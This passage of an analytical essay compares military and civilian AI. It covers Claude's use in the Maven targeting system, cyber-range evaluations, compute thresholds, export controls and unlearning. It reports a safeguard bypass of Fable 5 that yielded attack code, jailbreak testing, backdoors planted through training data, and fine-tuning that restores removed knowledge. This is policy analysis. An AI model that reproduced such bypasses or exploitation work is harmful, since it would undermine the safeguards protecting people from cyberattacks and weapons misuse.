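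For deployment, he suggests comparing the rate of civilian progress with the military progress that follows from it. If an improvement of x% in civilian capability leads to an improvement of y% in military capability, the ratio is y/x, and a value near one means that civilian and military AI are closely tied. For example, if a new model is 20% better at office work and makes a military planning tool 5% better, the ratio is 0.25. However, there is no agreed unit for either percentage. The ratio also measures how much the military gains, which isn't the same as how much an outsider can see.

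Hickey's most useful challenge to the dead-zone forecast is that evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, could allow detection with less disclosure than Vaynman and Volpe assume. Testers can give a model a set of tasks and report the results without seeing its weights or training data. Hickey imagines states examining one another's models this way, as the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

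However, an evaluation measures capability, and both a hospital and an army would want a capable model. Hickey also recognises that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon contains, because the weapon's owner can easily change the software. By contrast, inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and watch the other side destroy them.

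Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should focus on observable behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone. An agreement might forbid certain actions without restricting who may own the technology, but other countries could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Both works are also older than today's models. Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that AI was "poised to become highly integrated". In July 2024, Hickey thought that armed forces still made very limited use of foundation models and that the models were too unreliable for many military jobs. He expected civilian improvements to reach the armed forces more easily as those barriers fell. If armies use the same models as companies, inspectors will have a harder task than either work describes. At least some military AI will become easier to recognise, however, if armies come to rely on specialised models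 for drones and missiles.

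## How does one AI model come to serve commerce, science and war?

American forces already use commercial AI models in war, including Claude, which the American company Anthropic sells to businesses and the public. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, points out that the model people use to draft marketing emails also helped US forces attack Iran. Anthropic had trained Claude as a general model, and it reached the armed forces through a series of fairly modest changes.

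### Skills that carry over

Software that spots vehicles in drone footage learns from labelled pictures of vehicles and is of little use for anything else. A language model learns from web pages, books, computer code and much more. To predict the next piece of such varied text, it has to learn skills that many subjects share, such as following an argument or correcting a program. A model that is good at comparing long documents can help a company check contracts, a biologist review research papers, and an intelligence officer look for contradictions between agents' reports.

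A model that works well for civilian uses may lack some of what military work requires. It may translate a regional dialect badly even if it translates the standard language well, and it has no secret information unless somebody supplies it. A military customer therefore mainly changes the data connected to the model, its fine-tuning, the network it runs on and its safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and access rules that limit what users can obtain.

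### Claude's route to a classified network

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The same year, it began building the partnerships and seeking the approvals it needed to work for the US government, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Anthropic filed the complaint in a dispute with the Pentagon over two military uses of Claude that it had refused to allow. The complaint presents only Anthropic's side, but its account of how Claude reached the armed forces largely matches other sources.

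Classified networks are closed to the public internet, so analysts can't use Claude on them through its website. In November 2024, Anthropic arranged to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, explains that Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of language models, while classified networks offer very few. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that connecting a model to these systems took so much work that he couldn't easily activate others.

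In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic said these models were better at understanding defence documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. They also refused less often when users gave them classified material, which made them more useful to analysts who work with it every day.

The company also relaxed its written rules. Its government terms let agencies use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, a use its civilian terms prohibit.

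| What changes | Public Claude | Claude for national security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Files and web pages that users supply | Intelligence reports and military databases |
| Fine-tuning | For general use | Also for defence documents, languages and cybersecurity data |
| Model safeguards | More refusals and stricter terms of use | Fewer refusals and some extra permitted uses |
| Network | The internet | Classified networks |

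The table omits pre-training, the most expensive stage, because the military version builds on the same general training. Only Anthropic and its customers can tell how far the two sets of weights have since diverged.

A model's usefulness can depend more on the system around it than on the model itself. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an anonymous US official who pays for Claude at home and reports doing in 20 minutes what takes four hours on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. GenAI.mil also runs commercial frontier models, but the official said its users could not build agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) or give the AI access to their inboxes, and blamed the difference on these limits.

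### Finding a flaw in software

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used a new general-purpose model to look for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to check them. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration that the vulnerability was real.

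One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD failed to check part of an incoming network message properly, and an attacker could combine this with a second mistake to crash the machine remotely. A developer who wants to repair the flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first, and the model's search is the same for either. Demonstrating the flaw persuades a busy developer that the problem is real, but it also gives an attacker a start.

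Once a flaw is found, repairing it and attacking it require different work. The defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it, which can be slow. When Anthropic published its results, developers had not yet patched over 99% of the flaws that the model had found. The attacker has to turn the flaw into a reliable way in, which used to be difficult for AI models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. That gap between defensive and offensive skill narrowed sharply within about two months. Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the test.

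Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. They say general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting them. Outsiders can't inspect the training, and the general training data could still have included plenty of security writing, although the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. Their explanation is plausible, because a programmer who understands why code fails is well placed to break it.

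Figures from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, are consistent with this explanation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from the research organisation METR implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. We would expect similar trends if cyber skill came largely from skill with software, though they don't prove a common cause.

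The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

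A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the same range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, but two companies had now produced general models that could finish "The Last Ones".

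These results come from easier conditions than a real attacker would usually face. The AI Security Institute gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, which an army would often want it to do. The test still measures a skill that companies already pay for when they hire specialists to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses.

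Civilian and military users differ in what the developer permits them to do. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to exploit cyber vulnerabilities, yet its complaint lists software work for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's defence applications. Developers can also vary access within the civilian market. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and released Fable 5, a related model it described as safe for general use, to the public.

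### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's first AI models were specialised for finding objects of interest in the footage. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, radar, satellite images and other information on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

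In the Pentagon's demonstrations, Maven puts a box around a possible target. A user can select the target, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack from the same screen. Pentagon policy requires humans to choose all targets.

Language models were a late addition to this system. Claude became available to it after the Palantir agreement of November 2024. According to CSIS, language models let users ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections made by the specialised models. They also help with office work, such as finding the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

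The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described how Maven identifies targets and proposes ways to attack them.

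Claude's part in this is much less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post, whose sources said that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes this, describing Claude as an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together but does not itself recommend targets. Much of Maven, including its damage assessment, is older than any large language model.

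The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. If an officer asks Claude for the most important radar stations and Claude collects the answer from other modules, the officer sees Claude produce a ranked list of targets, even though specialised software found those targets. Without records from the system, outsiders can't tell how much of the ranking Claude did. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

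The pace of the strikes doesn't show how much Claude contributed either. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how long the planners had prepared. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Claude had not yet been added to Maven, so it didn't contribute to that gain. An unnamed official has claimed that language models then made targeting another five times faster, but no published measurement supports this.

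On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary American investigation found that intelligence records had not been updated to reflect the change. Klare reports that it is unclear whether AI contributed, though officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. A language model given the same outdated records could easily have made the same mistake, and a faster system leaves people less time to notice mistakes.

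The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven. In September 2026, Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier, along with about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. Michael had opposed Anthropic in the dispute, so his praise for the replacements deserves some caution. But the move itself is good evidence that Maven needed a capable general model and did not depend on Claude in particular.

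Vincent calls the new arrivals "military-tuned" frontier models. The models named are ChatGPT and Grok, which both began as consumer products, although the phrase could suggest that companies had developed a separate military kind of AI.

### Specialised military AI

Most of what a weapon does on the battlefield doesn't require a language model. A missile that has to recognise a ship in the last seconds of its flight needs a small, fast model trained on images of ships. In Maven, specialised vision models find objects, and language models then help people discuss them.

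Israel's forces used the Gospel and Lavender systems to help select targets in Gaza. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) says that neither is a foundation model, and that a narrow model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one. Armed forces could therefore have a great deal of AI without buying any from the companies that make chatbots.

This weakens any claim that military AI and commercial AI are the same. It matters less for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, where people work mostly with text and code, and general models learn to do those jobs from civilian material.

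### Cutting the armed forces off from commercial models

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models, partly because developers train these models on large amounts of information about ordinary people. An enemy might extract that information and use it for surveillance or to draw up target lists. The risk is real, but old training data will rarely show where somebody is today. An intelligence service would probably learn more by connecting a model to fresh location records or face-recognition software.

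Khlaaf and colleagues' argument about security is harder to answer. Armed forces normally want traceability, meaning a record of where every part of a critical system came from. Developers of commercial models can't fully trace the billions of web pages in their training data or everyone who rated the models' answers. An enemy could plant misleading text on websites that developers are likely to collect, or train a model to behave normally until a particular cue appears. Fine-tuning for military use might not remove the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

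They also say that neural networks can't solve tasks outside the data they learned from. That limit looks less restrictive than it did in 2024, because Mythos Preview can find new flaws after learning from ordinary code. But the flaws it found were in familiar kinds of software, so they don't refute the claim. Finding them also doesn't test how a model would perform on a battlefield where the enemy is trying to deceive it.

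A government that accepted their argument could train a general model for military use only. The United States could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take, since the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system in a single budget year. But any government would have to spend the money again for each new generation of model and compete with AI companies for chips and researchers, and most countries would struggle to do either.

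Data would be a bigger obstacle. If the military developer used the same web pages as everyone else, it would be just as unsure where they came from. If it used only documents it could trace and check, it would have far less text, and its model would probably be weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues ask governments to assess whether such models are possible and more accurate. They also concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data through its answers. Keeping the model on a classified network would at least limit who could query it.

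Michael worries about falling behind. He said in September that the lead among AI companies changes every month, maybe every week, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute with Anthropic. A military laboratory that produced one new model every two years would have the same problem. The Pentagon has responded by buying from more companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them but does not improve traceability.

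A cheaper option, because it requires no new training, would be for the Pentagon to keep general models out of targeting and weapons while allowing them in offices. It would lose the ability to question Maven in plain language and perhaps some speed, but Maven would probably remain useful, judging from the earlier exercises. The boundary would be awkward to enforce, because a summary that an analyst writes with a chatbot can become part of a target file the same day.

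Full separation would also leave the military with a general model of its own. That model could have a cleaner supply chain, but for intelligence and cyber work it would need to read documents, write code and find flaws about as well as commercial models do. Other countries' armed forces could still use any commercial model they were able to buy, copy or download.

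## Does AI have a line like the one between reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium?

A government that wants companies to use frontier models, but wants to keep their most dangerous uses rare, needs some point at which stricter rules begin. For uranium, that point is 20% enrichment. The strengths of that limit suggest five tests for a similar line in AI:

1. Measurement: someone other than the owner can check which side of the line an item is on.
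2. Danger: items above the line are much more dangerous than items below it.
3. Stability: the line means the same thing ten years later.
4. Crossing: getting across it takes time, and outsiders have a chance to notice.
5. Civilian demand: most civilian users have no need to go above it.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, doubt that AI has a comparable line. They argue that nuclear bombs need special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is essentially software. That is true of a finished model, but training one takes a great many chips. Hickey considers computing power the most promising input to watch, and lawmakers also started with it.

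### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra obligations on the developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

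A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders who don't know N and D have to estimate the total from the chips, the electricity and the length of the run.

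*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds because they are objective and let governments act before dangerous abilities appear. But the right threshold is hard to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Unlike a nuclear chain reaction, which needs a critical mass, AI has no known amount of compute at which a model suddenly becomes dangerous.

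The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time, as researchers find better training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. The paper's range of five to 14 months corresponds to gains of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about 4x a year.

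If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln r years. The table applies this formula to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It includes a rate of 6x a year, which is slightly above Ho and colleagues' range.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
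| 4x | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At any of these rates, a model that the American order would have covered could have an equally capable successor below the European line within three years. But Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so the figures may not hold for a particular skill such as hacking.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. The Commission would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same abilities, which would mean regulating more and more companies. Raising it as the leading developers spent more would keep the rules limited to those developers, but would exempt models that had recently counted as dangerous.

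A training-compute threshold differs most from the uranium enrichment line in the civilian demand for what lies above it. Power companies have no use for uranium enriched to 90%, but banks and software companies pay for the most capable models they can get, which are generally above the compute threshold.

### Compute spent on using a model

Developers can also make a model more capable after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways of staying below a compute threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model that already exists, or spend more compute each time the model runs. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Running the model for longer requires no extra training.

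If a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The user has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when success means the program crashes. Models can also improve their answers by reasoning for longer before they reply.

Ansari suggests that using more compute to run a model might let one trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. He gives no measurement for this, and the amount of extra compute needed surely varies by task. An attacker would also need that compute for every use, whereas a better-trained model would not require it. But the European and American thresholds both ignored compute used to run a model, so they would not have reflected any capability it adds.

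*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes it:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute in use)

With equal weights a and b, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would score the same if it used a hundred times as much compute to answer. This score would be a fairer proxy for ability but a worse legal line, because only training compute is known to the developer when training ends. Customers decide afterwards how much compute to use for answers, and the amount can change with every request.

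### Chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main metric in the rules is now total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

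A customs officer can look up a chip's specifications, but chip designers can work around limits on them. After the first US export limits, Nvidia sold China versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which the rules allowed. The Commerce Department restricted those versions too a year later.

A Chinese company could also rent the chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But since 19 November 2026, BIS has required exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other listed countries. Morrison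 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running nonstop at full speed, 750 chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. Real training runs are slower. The rule therefore leaves room for much ordinary business but makes it hard to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

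However, the line now depends on the customer as much as the chip. Chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The rule's main exemption for a particular civilian use covers commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show people. To apply the exemption, a data-centre operator has to know what its customer is running.

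### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration also tried to control finished models. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of certain models trained with 10^26 or more operations. This requirement covered only closed-weight models, not those whose weights anyone could download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. The control was therefore never tested in practice. The drift in training compute would have affected it too, and theft would have been hard to detect, since a thief can copy a file without removing the original.

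In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models by name, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after their release, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

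The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including a Chinese one, and that all of them could produce the demonstration. If so, the order cut foreigners off from something they could get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, though. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' evidence.

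On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on how to release future ones, and report malicious activity. Another developer could not tell from these conditions how capable a model can be before it needs a licence.

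### Capability levels

Developers' own safety policies track danger more directly, because they set levels according to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

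Anthropic's 2025 policy set two levels for a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower level if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons, and the higher level if it could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme that already had experts.

These levels pass the danger test almost by definition, but they are hard to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached the lower level, but it applied the stricter safeguards required there because it could not rule this out. An inspector can measure enrichment with an instrument, while a developer has to judge from tests, expert opinion and its own guess at what a determined user could achieve.

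Capability levels also give little warning. A state that enriches uranium past 20% has to run it through more centrifuges, but a developer can't test a model before it exists, so it may not discover that the model is over a line until training is finished. Capabilities can improve quickly between models, as when Anthropic's became far better at attacking the Firefox browser within about two months.

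The levels apply to the whole model, so keeping a dangerous ability from the public also means withholding the model's civilian uses. A model that can attack a power grid may also be the best one for accounting. A developer that withheld every such model from the public would lose most of its civilian sales.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic answered this question in June 2026 by releasing one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both cost the same to use, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

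Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity or most kinds of biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through.

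The same model can have different safeguards for different users:

| Users | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public | On | On |
| Approved cyber defenders | Lifted | On |
| Approved biology researchers (planned at launch) | On | Lifted |

Anthropic gives an example of why biologists might want access. Gene therapies often use a simple virus to carry genetic material into cells. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The skill could speed up the development of treatments but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

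In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Access tiers therefore serve civilian demand well, unlike the other AI lines. The figure doesn't measure the value of each session, so a drug company might consider itself badly served even if most users noticed nothing.

The line between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is one of access, since both use the same weights and the dangerous skill remains in them. The classifiers run on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them. Stolen low-enriched uranium, by contrast, still contains the uranium-238 that keeps it from being weapons-grade. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to refuse certain requests, and that safeguard is in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it.

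Users can also try to get around the classifiers. Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers, who spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it keeps records of all traffic for 30 days to help spot attacks.

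Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing models in use, such as monitoring requests and limiting access, and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Access tiers, for example, can limit what a hostile customer gets from Anthropic but have no effect on a government that has its own copy.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

To separate civilian from military AI in the model itself, as enrichment separates reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, a developer would have to produce weights without the dangerous knowledge. One way is unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it answers badly on chosen subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal processing of those subjects. RMU sharply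 reduced scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) showed that most of the knowledge was still in the model and that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could recover it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of AI models from the start of training. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then had a small AI model judge the flagged ones. This filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the others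 on general tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, far more than earlier unlearning methods had. Filtering is a little like diluting uranium, because the protection goes with the weights and takes work to undo. However, the models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a user with the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, could get around much of the filter.

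The models were also small. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the 6 × N × D formula, less than 1/400 of the European threshold. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and the virus-shell result is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is practical.

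Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a training method that tolerates some filtering mistakes. They let documents labelled as dangerous adjust only a chosen part of the network, then deleted that part after training. Unlabelled documents on the same subject tended to affect that part too, so some of what the model learned from them was also deleted. When they used the method to remove biology knowledge from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. If the method worked at full size, a developer could keep the complete model for approved biologists and give everyone else a version that really lacked the knowledge. But the test used a tiny model and Wikipedia's biology articles rather than weapons instructions.

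Filtering training data looks more promising for biology than for cybersecurity. Making a pathogen more dangerous takes specialised facts and procedures, which appear in relatively few documents. A developer could also filter out published attacks on software, but Anthropic says Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from general improvements. Removing that skill might require removing much of what makes the model a good programmer.

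The ability to plan would be even harder to remove from a model. An officer moving fuel to an airbase needs to compare routes, quantities and deadlines, as a supermarket does when it restocks its stores. A developer could leave military manuals out of the training text, but an army has its own copies and can put them in the prompt.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, draws the line at systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that these pose the greatest danger. A program that predicts protein shapes is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent, but it leaves the action to people. Aguirre would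 let companies develop such tools, with stricter rules for systems that combine more of the three properties.

He backs this up with limits on computing. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, he proposes regulating models above 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^18 operations a second, and banning them above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 operations a second. The upper speed limit equals about 100,000 H100 chips. These limits would be easier to check than autonomy or intelligence, which have no agreed scale, but the capabilities possible within the training limit would change over time, as with any training limit.

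The combination is a better guide to danger than compute alone, at least for Aguirre's main concern, people losing control of AI. But a developer may need only an afternoon to turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it work in a loop. Businesses also want that combination, since an assistant that can finish a job by itself saves more labour than one that waits for instructions.

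Aguirre's line would not separate civilian from military AI either. A missile that recognises ships is autonomous but narrow, so it could fall below the line. A model that helped officers choose targets but left each decision to them could also fall below it. A civilian agent that ran an entire company might be above it.

### The candidates compared

The scores in this table are judgements, and they assume that developers cooperate with the measurement.

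| Line | Measurable | Tracks danger | Stable | Slow and visible to cross | Most civilian demand below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 20% | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Chip performance | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Weights of models above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Capability levels | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
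| Access tiers | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Data filtering, for biology | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Filtering has no outright failures in the table, but its scores are the least certain because they come from small models and cover only one subject.

Regulators can combine several lines. Ansari sees compute thresholds as a useful first screen for models that need closer attention. A regulator could require tests for those models, and the results could determine which users get full access. This would spare small developers the cost of testing and let most people use a strong model. It would still miss dangerous models trained below the threshold, and the access rules would stop working once someone copied the weights.

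## Who pays for nuclear technology, and who pays for AI?

Drawing any of these lines in AI would restrict companies that make their money by selling capable models. When American officials first made rules for nuclear technology, there were no such companies to restrict, because the government had paid for nearly all of the technology and owned the plants.

### The weapons complex behind the first power stations

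The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years, which is roughly $34 billion at 2026 prices. In its peak year, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of American GDP. Companies did much of the work as government contractors. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus one dollar.

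Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into making fissile material. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Hanford and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about 80% of it, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%. This most expensive part of the project was also the part most useful to a power industry. For decades, American power companies had their uranium enriched in plants the government had built for weapons.

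The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a state monopoly in the United States. A new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all fissile material in the country and almost every plant that could make it. Private companies could not own power reactors until 1954, the year after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, when Congress let them do so under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them, and Congress did not allow private ownership of fuel until 1964.

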